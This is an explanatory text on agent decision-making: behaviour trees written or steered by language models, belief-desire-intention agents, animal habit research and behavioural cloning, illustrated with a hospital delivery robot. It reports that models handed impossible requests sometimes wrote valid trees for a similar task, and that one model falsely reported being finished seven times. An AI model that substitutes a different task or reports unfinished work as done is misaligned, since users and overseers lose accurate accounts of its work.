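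In this example the robot is still following rules, with priorities that change, because the numbers depend only on the present situation. If each branch instead simulated the next hour and returned the predicted number of scans, the node would be searching over predicted outcomes. It would then choose a branch that rescanned old tubes.

### When a language model writes the tree

Writing a tree by hand requires knowing both the robot and the notation, so several groups have used language models to write trees from descriptions in ordinary language.

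In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small language model on 5,204 pairs of task descriptions and behaviour trees. Another model had produced these trees by varying 570 trees from robotics projects. They tested the small model on 52 simulated tasks, such as driving through a series of waypoints or sorting objects on a table. Given only the task and a list of permitted actions, it wrote a tree that achieved the goal in 44 cases (85%), compared with 37 for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 hadn't been trained on the task and tree pairs, however. Adding a sample tree to the prompt raised GPT-5's score to 44 and the small model's to 48.

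The paper's headline success rates, 90% without a sample tree and 98% with one, come from a version with error recovery. This version rejects trees with faulty syntax or unknown actions. If the robot meets a failure the tree can't handle, the model writes a replacement branch during the task. Because the rules can change as the robot works, the 85% is a better guide to what a tree written once can do.

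*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a robot's behaviour tree. The robot's software gives the model a "contract", a list of the robot's skills and the types of node a tree may contain, and checks the tree before running it. With templates for common patterns such as searching several rooms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a valid tree at the first attempt for all 110 simulated tasks and completed 106 of them. Gemma, a smaller model, completed 91 tasks with templates. Without them, it wrote 97 valid trees at the first attempt but completed only 55 tasks.

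Each model was also given ten requests that the robot had no skills to carry out. The models refused five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. For most of the others, they wrote a valid tree for a similar task. For example, a model asked to call the elevator might have the robot drive to it and wait. Such trees passed the check because they used only permitted skills.

In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) trained a language model to write behaviour trees for groups of simulated robots. They measured only whether each tree was valid and how closely it resembled a reference tree. On 50 test commands, training raised the share of valid trees from 0% to 72% when the prompt contained no examples, and from 94% to 98% when it contained two. They warn that a valid tree may still not do what the user wanted.

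A behaviour tree may contain the right actions in the wrong order. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) tested for this error with invented physical rules that determine the safe order for moving objects, so no model could have learned them beforehand. Small models trained on these rules wrote trees that scored 0.85, where 1 means that every pair of objects is in the right order and guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 0.61 even though it could look the rules up. Trees with an invalid format counted as zero, so the scores reflect both format and ordering errors.

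A program can check more than whether a tree uses only permitted actions. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to combine commands such as closing the gripper with a test of the robot's position. A program can look for this pattern before the robot moves, but somebody has to think of each pattern first. A tree that makes the hospital robot scan the same tube all day uses only permitted actions, so it would pass unless the hospital had a check for repeated scans.

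### When a language model decides inside a leaf

A programmer can also write the tree by hand and leave some choices within it to a language model. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), each active node gives the model a short list of skills and objects to choose from. The program uses the model to calculate each option's probability as a continuation of the text describing the task, then picks the most probable. The program doesn't predict and compare the options' outcomes, but the network may do so internally when it computes the probabilities.

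In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to sort four objects into bins. When each node offered the model only the options for its own stage, the robot finished 18 of 30 attempts. When the model saw the options for all stages at once, the robot finished none. After the robot picked up an object, the model kept choosing to pick something up, and the program rejected the choice each time. The comparison is good evidence that the tree helps, but not that the model chooses well, because the first version offered only one skill at the stage where the second got stuck.

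The tree also determined when a stage was finished, using facts from the simulator rather than the model's reports. Across four manipulation tasks, the robot completed 102 of 120 attempts. The model reported eight times that it was finished, but in seven of those cases the simulator showed that it wasn't, so the robot carried on. A real robot would have to establish the same facts with its sensors.

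The choices themselves were less dependable. In 120 saved situations, the model made between 90 and 113 correct choices, depending on the order in which the program listed the options. Wake and Wagle also added an option to abstain when none of the others was right. The model abstained in 28 of 30 such cases, but it chose the right answer in only 17 of the 30 cases that had one.

A tree with a language model in one of its leaves still limits which actions the robot can take and when, but the model chooses within those limits. Suppose the hospital lets a language model decide which tube to deliver first, but tests "holding a new tube" against the laboratory's records. The model may choose badly, but it can't make the robot scan an old tube. If the hospital also lets the model judge from a photograph whether a tube is new, the tree will send the robot to scan an old tube whenever the model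 mistakes it for a new one.

The safety proof for the staircase holds for any second child, so that child can be a language model. But the proof requires a guard that works without the model, and steps small enough for the guard to correct. The guard can correct a drive of a few centimetres, but it can't undo handing a blood sample to the wrong person.

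## How does a belief-desire-intention agent choose what to do?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it would like to bring about (its desires) and what it has settled on doing (its intentions). It usually carries out an intention by following a ready-made plan from its plan library. It normally continues with that plan until the plan finishes, fails or is interrupted by something important, whereas a behaviour tree rechecks its priorities on every tick. The terms come from everyday talk about people, but in a program a belief can be just a database entry.

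### Why commit to a plan?

The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. Someone who intends to go to a meeting no longer weighs whether to go. She works out how to get there and ignores invitations that clash with the meeting.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for agents with limited time to think. In decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. But the longer an agent spends calculating this, the more likely the world is to change and make the answer out of date.

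Plans give the agent a definite problem to work on, such as how to get tube 12 to the laboratory by noon. They also let it dismiss some options quickly. A "compatibility filter" discards any new option that clashes with an existing plan, so the agent doesn't spend time evaluating it. If a nurse asks the hospital robot to fetch linen from another building, the filter drops the request because the robot couldn't be back by noon. A second mechanism, the filter override, makes exceptions for things like fire alarms. The filter has to be much quicker than the reasoning it replaces, so Bratman and colleagues accept that it may sometimes block a compatible option or let a clashing one through.

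An imaginary repair robot, Rosie, illustrates the difficulty of deciding when to reconsider a plan. Rosie brings a new picture tube to a broken computer screen and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Rosie should reconsider the plan, since turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In another version, the old tube can be repaired. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but comparing the two takes so long that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and move on to the next job.

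An agent is cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of a clashing option, and bold when it keeps to the plan anyway. No override can be right every time. As the paper points out, an agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option straight away, because it would already have to know the result of its deliberation.

This design still compares options, but less often. Lecture slides titled *Practical Reasoning Agents* quote Bratman's definition of practical reasoning as "weighing conflicting considerations for and against competing options". The systems engineers later built mostly replaced this weighing with a choice among stored plans.

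### Stored procedures on a robot

One of the first belief-desire-intention agents was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) used it to control a robot called Flakey. They objected that most planning programs worked out an entire course of action before acting, however urgent the situation. These programs also built every plan from scratch, although many useful plans come from instruction or training.

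PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress, which serve as its intentions. Each procedure has a body and an invocation condition, which works much like the "if" part of a production rule. The body mostly lists subgoals instead of motor commands. For example, the procedure for going to a room is roughly to plan a route, leave the current room and follow the route. The robot picks a procedure for each subgoal only when that subgoal comes up, so it can set off before it knows what obstacles it will meet.

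Other procedures respond to facts instead of goals. Georgeff and Lansky imagined the robot Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. It planned a route, found its way along corridors, avoided obstacles and stopped when something completely blocked its path. When someone typed in that one of the station's jets had failed, Flakey interrupted its journey to diagnose the fault, following a NASA procedure for the space shuttle. The paper shows that the design could work on a real robot, but it gives no success rates and doesn't compare the design with a conventional planner.

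Flakey also did some searching. One of its procedures worked out a route from a map showing which rooms were on which corridors. If several procedures fitted the same goal, "metalevel" procedures could select between them, or determine that there was no time left for deliberation.

### From decision trees to stored plans

Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain in *BDI Agents* why a program might need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which put arriving aircraft in order and issued instructions for meeting their landing times. The wind can change while the system is working out the best order or while the aircraft are following it. If the system started again after every change, it would spend its time calculating instead of issuing instructions, but if it never reconsidered, it might keep to an order that no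 longer worked. It therefore has to store its current choice, which is its intention, and stick to it between reviews.

In Rao and Georgeff's theory, an agent forms an intention by comparing its options. Suppose the hospital robot can use the corridor, which takes 5 minutes if it is clear and 20 if it is blocked, or the lift, which always takes 7. The corridor is clear 80% of the time. Rao and Georgeff would represent this as two possible worlds, one where the corridor is clear and one where it is blocked. The robot's beliefs give the probability of each world, and its desires give the value of each route in each world. The corridor takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the lift is better, and the robot's intention includes only the lift.

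They then drop the numerical probabilities and values, because designers often have no good estimates of them. A robot, for example, either believes that the corridor is clear or does not. The resulting logics for beliefs, desires and intentions were too complex to run as programs. Rao (1996) noted that a large gap remained between these logics and the working systems, which stored the three attitudes as ordinary data. To narrow it, he defined a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), with exact rules for what an agent does at each step.

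### One cycle of AgentSpeak(L)

An AgentSpeak(L) agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose an event. An event is a change in the agent's beliefs or a new goal.
2. Find the relevant plans, which are the ones written for this kind of event.
3. Keep the applicable plans, whose context (a list of conditions) is true according to the agent's current beliefs.
4. Select one applicable plan and make it an intention. If the event was a subgoal of an existing intention, the new plan goes on top of that intention.
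5. Choose one intention and carry out its next step. The step may be an action, a check of the agent's beliefs or a new subgoal, which becomes a new event.

The programmer supplies three selection functions, which make the choices in the first, fourth and fifth steps. The function for plans can simply take the first one in the library.

Here are two plans for the hospital robot, in ordinary words:

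```
Plan 1: corridor
  Event:    new goal to deliver a tube
  Context:  holding the tube, and no belief that the corridor is blocked
  Body:     drive down the main corridor to the laboratory;
            scan the tube; set it down

Plan 2: lift
  Event:    new goal to deliver a tube
  Context:  holding the tube, and the lift is working
  Body:     drive to the service lift; ride to the laboratory;
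            scan the tube; set it down
```

The robot is at the ward holding tube 12 when it receives the goal to deliver the tube. Both plans are relevant. The robot has no belief that the corridor is blocked and believes that the lift is working, so both plans are also applicable. The selection function picks Plan 1 because it comes first, and the robot sets off down the corridor.

Halfway along the corridor, the robot finds a bed in the way. The driving action fails, and the robot adds the belief that the corridor is blocked. Rao's original language didn't define what should happen next, but many later BDI languages return to the goal and look for another applicable plan. Plan 1 has failed and its context is now false, but Plan 2 is still applicable, so the robot turns round, takes the lift and delivers the tube. If the lift had also been out of order, the robot would have had no plan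 left and the goal would have failed. Any larger plan that included this goal would also have failed, unless it had an alternative.

The retry depends on how the programmer wrote the context of Plan 2. Because deliveries start at the ward, the programmer might have included "at the ward" in the context. The plan would then have been applicable at the start but not halfway down the corridor, and the robot would have given up even though a working lift was nearby.

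### Does a BDI agent search?

The robot tests a plan by physically carrying it out, so a failed plan can have lasting effects. The robot has to drive back along the corridor, and if Plan 1 had failed because it dropped the tube, Plan 2 could not have recovered the blood. The retry resembles a common search method in which a program follows one possibility until it fails, then goes back and tries the next, but the program does this only in its calculations and loses only computing time. The robot also never compares the two plans. It would use the corridor whenever it seemed clear, even if the lift were faster. A basic BDI agent generates several candidates but doesn't predict their outcomes, so it is a rule-following agent.

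A programmer can change this by writing a different selection function. As with the utility nodes of a behaviour tree, if the function scores each applicable plan by its predicted outcome, the agent is searching, though only among plans that somebody has already written.

Adding a planner can remove even that limit. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes agents that, when no stored plan applies, build a new one or find a way to make a stored plan applicable. *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning* notes that typical BDI languages rely on plan libraries supplied by the user, and develops a language that can also plan. In the related language CANPlan, a programmer can mark certain goals for planning. Before starting on one of these goals, the agent looks for a combination of stored plans that should succeed all the way through. The hospital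 robot could then discover before it set off that the lift stops one floor short of the laboratory, provided its model of the building included this fact.

CANPlan combines existing plans. A planner that starts from single actions can also produce plans that nobody wrote, such as a plan to rescan if its criterion is the number of scans.

### When does it pay to reconsider?

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent by when they drop an intention. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the intention. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops the intention if they require it. An open-minded agent can also drop the intention when its desires change. If the laboratory closes early, the single-minded robot stops the delivery, but the blindly committed one rejects the news. If the doctor no longer wants the test, only the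 open-minded robot stops.

How often an agent should check for such changes is partly an empirical question. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented a simulated robot and world, both with adjustable settings. They expected the best strategy to depend largely on the robot's world. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this with a simplified version in which an agent moves around a grid and earns points by reaching holes. The holes appear and disappear, so a target may be gone before the agent gets there. They measured success as the share of available points the agent earned.

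The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, how much time planning took and how long the agent followed a plan before reconsidering. The boldest agents finished every plan they started, while the most cautious ones reconsidered after every step. All of them became less effective as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better when planning was slow, because cautious ones spent too much time planning. Cautious agents did better when planning was quick and the world changed rapidly, because they stopped heading for holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby.

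A calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose a delivery has ten stages, and the cautious robot spends 10 seconds reconsidering at each, or 100 seconds in all. On one delivery in 20 the laboratory has closed, and reconsidering saves a wasted drive of 300 seconds, which averages 15 seconds per delivery. The bold robot is therefore faster on average. If the laboratory closed on half of all deliveries, reconsidering would save an average of 150 seconds, and the cautious robot would be faster. The cautious robot would also be faster if the laboratory closed on only one delivery in 20 but reconsidering took 1 second per stage, since it would then spend 10 seconds to save an average of 15.

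Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent improved if it reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of its target. Bratman and colleagues had given this job to the filter override. Reconsidering this way works well if the agent can notice relevant events with little effort, as it can in a small grid where the program reports every change. But a hospital robot may have no easy way to find out that a laboratory three corridors away has closed.

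All the agents in these tests chose targets and planned routes, so the results are about how often to reconsider. They don't show whether stored plans do better than search.

### Proving what an agent will choose

Because a BDI agent stores its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, a computer can check statements about them. Model checking explores every state that the program can reach, while ordinary testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. The model checker either confirms that a property holds in every state or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

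Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built a model checker for BDI programs and applied it to agents for satellites, a search-and-rescue robot and a car's cruise control. They separated the agent, which makes decisions such as whether to accelerate, from the control software that carries out the movements, and checked only the agent. The model checker gave the agent every combination of sensor reports that the researchers allowed for, including some that might never occur together, so they could check its decisions without a detailed model of physics.

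This method suits properties such as "the robot never scans a tube that it believes it has already scanned". If the model checker confirms this property, the robot will never choose such a scan, whatever its sensors report. But the robot's beliefs can be wrong, so it could still scan a tube twice if the barcode reader misreads the barcode.

Proving that something eventually happens requires further assumptions. For example, the claim "Every tube that the robot picks up reaches the laboratory" is false if the sensors can report forever that both routes are blocked. The researchers can prove the claim if they assume that one route will eventually open, but someone then has to show by other means that this assumption is true of the hospital.

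The number of cases also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no sensor reports have 1,024 possible combinations at one step and more than a million over two steps. Many of these lead to the same state, which needs to be examined only once, but the growth still limits the size of the programs the checker can handle.

### Learned parts and what they do to the proofs

Researchers increasingly replace parts of the BDI cycle with machine learning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 papers on such combinations, 50 of which used language models. It includes papers whose designs could be mapped onto the BDI cycle, even if they never use the term BDI, so the figures don't show how many people build BDI agents in the older sense.

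Eighty-one of the papers deal with belief representation, planning or both. Only seven deal with revising beliefs, three with filtering intentions, and none with generating the options from which an agent forms its intentions. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid some of these steps because those steps require reliable, checkable output, which neural networks don't readily provide.

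How much a learned component weakens a proof depends on its role in the agent. If a neural network turns camera images into beliefs, the model checker can still check every belief the network might produce. The proof about the robot's choices still holds, but those choices may be wrong for the actual situation if the network misreads the images. In an older approach, a learned model selects from an existing plan library, for instance by using decision trees to estimate which plan is likely to succeed. A model checker can handle this too, by considering every applicable plan the learned model could select each time. If a property holds for every possible selection, it holds for whichever plans the model selects.

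The difficulty is greater when a language model writes the plans, as it does in most of the recent planning work in the survey. The library is no longer fixed, so nobody can check all the plans in advance. Most of these systems also write their plans as ordinary text, and a phrase such as "take the tube to the lab if possible" doesn't specify what counts as possible or what to do otherwise. Agiollo and Omicini recommend that language models write plans in a formal notation, so that a program can check them for errors before the agent acts. Some of the systems they describe also simulate a plan's results with a world model, which reintroduces search.

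In other systems, intentions exist only implicitly in the numbers inside a neural network, so a model checker has no record of them to examine and an operator can't look up why the robot turned left. Beliefs are also harder to correct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a fact added to a traditional knowledge base stays there, whereas a fact typed into a language model's prompt lasts only for that query or session. A technician could change the BDI robot's record to "the lift is out of order" once, and every later choice of plan would take it into account. If the robot relied on a language model instead, its software would have to store the fact elsewhere and add it to the prompt each time, and the model might still send the robot to the lift.

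## What are habits, and how does a machine learn them by imitation?

A habit is a response that a situation triggers even after the animal or person no longer wants its outcome. Someone who has moved house may drive to the old address after work without meaning to. The driver learned this rule by making the same journey many times. A machine can learn rules in a similar way, through imitation learning.

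### The devaluation experiment

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these possibilities by making the food unappealing to rats that had already learned to press.

They trained the rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. (Experimenters usually create such an aversion by making the rat feel sick after eating.) Finally, they gave the rats the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The first group pressed less than the controls.

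The control rats had an equally strong aversion, so a bad experience with food can't by itself explain the difference. Since no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't discover that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was bad. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

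Researchers later gave rats much more training before spoiling the food. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews the results. Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the food was spoiled, but extensively trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, so their pressing had become a habit.

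Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods, however, stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In some experiments, the last action before the reward, putting the head into the food tray, also stayed sensitive. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when a rat no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes the amount of food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat loses this experience because it presses at a steady rate. Rats formed habits after little training if the food depended only weakly on how fast they pressed.

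Brain damage could also affect whether rats acted by habit or toward a goal. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, or to its supply of dopamine remained goal-directed despite extensive training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex behaved as if by habit after only moderate training. This suggests that the brain has at least two ways of choosing an action, and that either can take over from the other.

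### Does a habit contain a score?

Daw and colleagues propose that habits depend on cached values. A cached value is a single number that estimates how much long-run reward an animal can expect from taking an action in a given situation. It resembles the utility that ACT-R attaches to a rule. If pressing the lever has a high cached value, making the rat averse to the food doesn't lower it, because the number contains no record of what the reward was. The value would fall only after the rat pressed the lever and got the food it now dislikes.

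In their model, a second system searches. It works out that pressing delivers a pellet and that going to the tray then means eating it, and it evaluates the pellet by what the rat wants now. For each action, the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. Search makes good use of limited experience, but each step of the calculation adds error. Cached values need more experience but are easy to look up. Search therefore controls pressing at first, and cached values take over later. Going to the tray takes one less search step, so search keeps control of it. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the cached values stay uncertain for longer. Simulations of the model reproduced this pattern.

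A rat that acts on cached values doesn't predict which outcome will follow, but it still chooses by comparing expected rewards. A hospital robot that worked this way could therefore develop a habit of rescanning old tubes, just as one built on ACT-R could.

*Habits without values* (2019) presents a model of habits that leaves out rewards. An action becomes habitual only because the animal has taken it often in that situation. Suppose the hospital robot has a habit strength for the corridor and another for the lift, both starting at 0. Each time it takes one route, that route's strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and the other's moves a tenth of the way towards 0. After 20 trips down the corridor, the corridor's strength is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The strength would be the same if every tube had arrived late, because the calculation doesn't include reward.

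Something other than habit has to choose the corridor first. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues pair the habit system with a goal-directed one that does learn from rewards. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials the reward rates switched. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit system went on favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. Rewards therefore affect these habits indirectly, by changing which actions the goal-directed system favours. A robot could form a value-free habit of rescanning, but only if another part of it had already chosen rescanning many times.

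Devaluation experiments can't distinguish between these two accounts, because both predict that a habit will survive devaluation. Miller and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their value-free model. First, people and animals often repeat their previous choices regardless of the result, which the model explains directly. Second, brain activity related to cached values overlaps heavily with activity related to search, mostly in regions that goal-directed behaviour depends on. If habits were based on cached values, we would expect to find those values mainly in the regions that habits depend on.

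### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that repetition also turns actions into habits in people. Their participants pressed keys to get two snacks, then ate one of them until they were full. Those with one day of training then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's task, and none produced such an effect. In another, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by pressing the pedal for that wrist. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed its pedal. The longer practice didn't make them more likely to do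 so.

Two more groups failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. In both studies, most participants kept responding for the food they had eaten, even after only one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task produced habits so quickly that two more days made no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the food, because they could take it home and didn't have to eat it during the test. Their study used money instead, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more habitual responding than one, and most students in both groups stopped working for the devalued outcome. Those who didn't stop had often misunderstood the instructions.

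A different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, didn't reveal habits either (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who used a game-like phone app in daily life became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. An exploratory analysis in the same study linked learning from cached values to goal-directed behaviour rather than to habits, which is what Miller and colleagues would expect. People also show habitual responses when they are forced to answer very quickly, which suggests that they have habits but can usually override them.

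The theory of habits therefore rests mainly on experiments with rats, and even in rats the effect of training depends on the task. The dispute over the snacks also shows that we can't call a behavior a habit just because it persists. We also have to know that the person no longer wants the outcome.

### Behavioural cloning

On the value-free account, the habit system learns by copying what another system in the same brain does. Behavioural cloning trains a machine in much the same way, except that the machine copies a separate demonstrator, called the expert. The method needs only recordings that pair what the expert observed with what the expert did.

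Suppose hospital porters steer the robot by remote control for a few weeks while a computer records the camera images and the steering commands. A neural network receives each image and gives a probability for each possible command, say left, straight on, right and stop. The usual measure of its error is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the command the porter chose. If the porter turned left, a probability of 0.9 for left gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all the recordings.

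The finished policy takes in an image and either carries out the most probable command or picks one at random according to the probabilities. Training used no reward or count of delivered tubes, and nobody had to define a good delivery. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that not needing a reward is the method's main attraction, since demonstrating a task is often easier than writing down a reward for it.

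An early example is ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It was a small neural network that steered a van, using a coarse camera image of the road to choose among a few dozen steering directions. A later version learned to steer in minutes from a person's driving. But a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau created these examples by shifting each image to look as though the van had drifted to one side and changing the steering direction to one that would bring the van back.

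### How small errors add up

When a policy makes a mistake, it changes the input it receives next, whereas a network that misclassifies one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If the cloned robot drifts towards the wall, its camera shows a view that the porters rarely recorded, so the robot is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a drive takes T steps, and the clone makes a mistake with probability e at each step as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on costs 1. At any given step, the probability that the robot has already gone wrong is at most T × e. Adding this up over all T steps gives a total expected cost of at most

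T × (T × e) = T²e

With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the limit is 2,500 × 0.01 = 25. The exact total is about 11, because the robot is less likely to have gone wrong in the early steps. But as long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the drive still roughly quadruples the total. If the robot could correct each mistake immediately, each would add only 1 to the total, which would be T × e, or 0.5.

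An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") aims for this lower figure. It begins with ordinary behavioural cloning and then repeats three steps:

1. Let the cloned policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
3. Add these answers to the training data and train the policy again.

If the robot drifts towards the wall, a porter labels those images "steer left", and the next version learns from these examples how to recover. The policy now makes few errors in the situations its own actions create, so one mistake no longer leads to a series of them.

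The lower figure holds only if mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure recoverability by the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert acts from then on. If this is 1, the total is still 0.5. But if the robot can drop the tube at the first step and lose the whole delivery, one action can do as much harm as 50 steps, and the limit goes back up to 25. DAgger also requires an expert available throughout training and a partly trained robot driving around the hospital.

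### When longer tasks need no more recordings

Foster and colleagues showed that behavioural cloning can do much better than the T² calculation suggests. That calculation takes the error rate per step as given. They instead analysed each run as a whole and asked how well the policy does after training on n recorded runs.

Suppose a candidate policy would go wrong somewhere in one run out of every 100. It must then disagree with the porter somewhere in about one recording out of 100, so several hundred recordings will probably expose the disagreement and rule the candidate out. It doesn't matter whether each run has 50 steps or 5,000. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most about

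R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the most that a whole run can earn. The horizon, which is the number of steps in a run, doesn't appear. The older analysis had the same expression multiplied by the horizon. The log loss makes this possible because adding it up over the steps gives the log loss for the whole run.

This result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, the policy uses the same weights at every step, and R stays fixed. Using a separate policy for each step would make the number of candidates grow with the horizon. Treating R as fixed is reasonable if the robot earns 1 for delivering the tube and 0 otherwise. If it can earn 1 at every step, R grows with the horizon and so does the shortfall, though in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues show that under the three conditions, asking the expert for corrections brings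 no general improvement, but DAgger can still help when a particular problem has features it can exploit.

They tested the theory with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. In both cases they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and then cloned it. The clone's shortfall, relative to the reward available, didn't grow with the length of the task.

### Steering is harder to copy than choosing

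A clone can match the porter exactly if the possible commands are left, right, straight on and stop, but if the command is a steering angle, the clone will almost always be slightly off, perhaps choosing 3.1 degrees when the porter chose 3. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that such small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a 1-millimetre error that grew by 10% per step would reach about 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

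This can happen even in a stable system, where a small disturbance dies away if left alone. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to steering, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which machine it has, and a correction that steadies one makes the other swing more widely. Leaving the steering alone would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. So any policy the learner chooses will do badly on one of the two machines.

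The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings and produces a simple policy. Here, "simple" means that a small change in what the policy observes causes only a small change in its action, and that any randomness is the same in all situations. More complex policies can avoid this result. One option is action chunking, in which the network outputs a short sequence of actions and the robot carries them out before observing again. The network doesn't compare this sequence with alternatives, so chunking isn't search. Another option is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action.

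Engineers had usually justified diffusion policies by their ability to learn several ways of doing the same task. If half the porters steer round a bed on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs one angle and is trained to minimise its average squared error will learn the average, which is straight into the bed. A diffusion policy can produce either of the two real routes. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it may also help when the expert has only one way of doing the task.

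In a simulation of an especially difficult system, ordinary behavioural cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and better still with chunks of four or eight actions. But a policy that did nothing had smaller final errors than any trained policy, because the system was stable and its errors didn't build up.

These are worst cases. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavioural cloning works if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations and the expert brings the system back on course from all of them. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose. But if the system is unstable when left alone and the recordings lack this spread, even complex policies can't prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

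### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also match the recordings well for the wrong reason. Suppose the robot has a lamp, visible to its camera, that turns red whenever it brakes. When somebody steps into the corridor, the porter brakes and keeps the brake on for several seconds, so the lamp is red in nearly all the recorded images of braking. The network can therefore get a very low loss by learning "if the lamp is red, brake", which is easier than learning to recognise people.

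When the robot drives by itself, the lamp stays off until the robot brakes, and the robot doesn't brake because the lamp is off, so it hits the first person who steps into its path. If it does brake for some other reason, the lamp turns red and the robot may never start again. Pim de Haan and colleagues named this problem causal confusion in 2019, using a similar example with a car's dashboard brake light.

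More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the lamp predicts braking just as well in all of them. An engineer can cover the lamp, but the network might then use the robot's falling speed, which is harder to remove because the robot may need it for steering. DAgger is more reliable. It collects images where the lamp is off and a person is in the way, and the porter marks them "brake". The shortcut then increases the loss, so training moves the network away from it.

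The expert's reasons can also be missing from the recordings. If a porter stops because a nurse calls out, and the robot has no microphone, the network can't learn the porter's rule, only to stop when it sees whatever happens to appear in the images when the porter stops.

### Cloned robots and language models

By 2026, many robot policies were much more general than ALVINN. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output movements. Developers train them in large part by imitation. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a smaller and widely used design, learns a single task from demonstrations. Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and reported success rates of 80–90% on delicate tasks such as slotting a battery into place, after about ten minutes of demonstrations.

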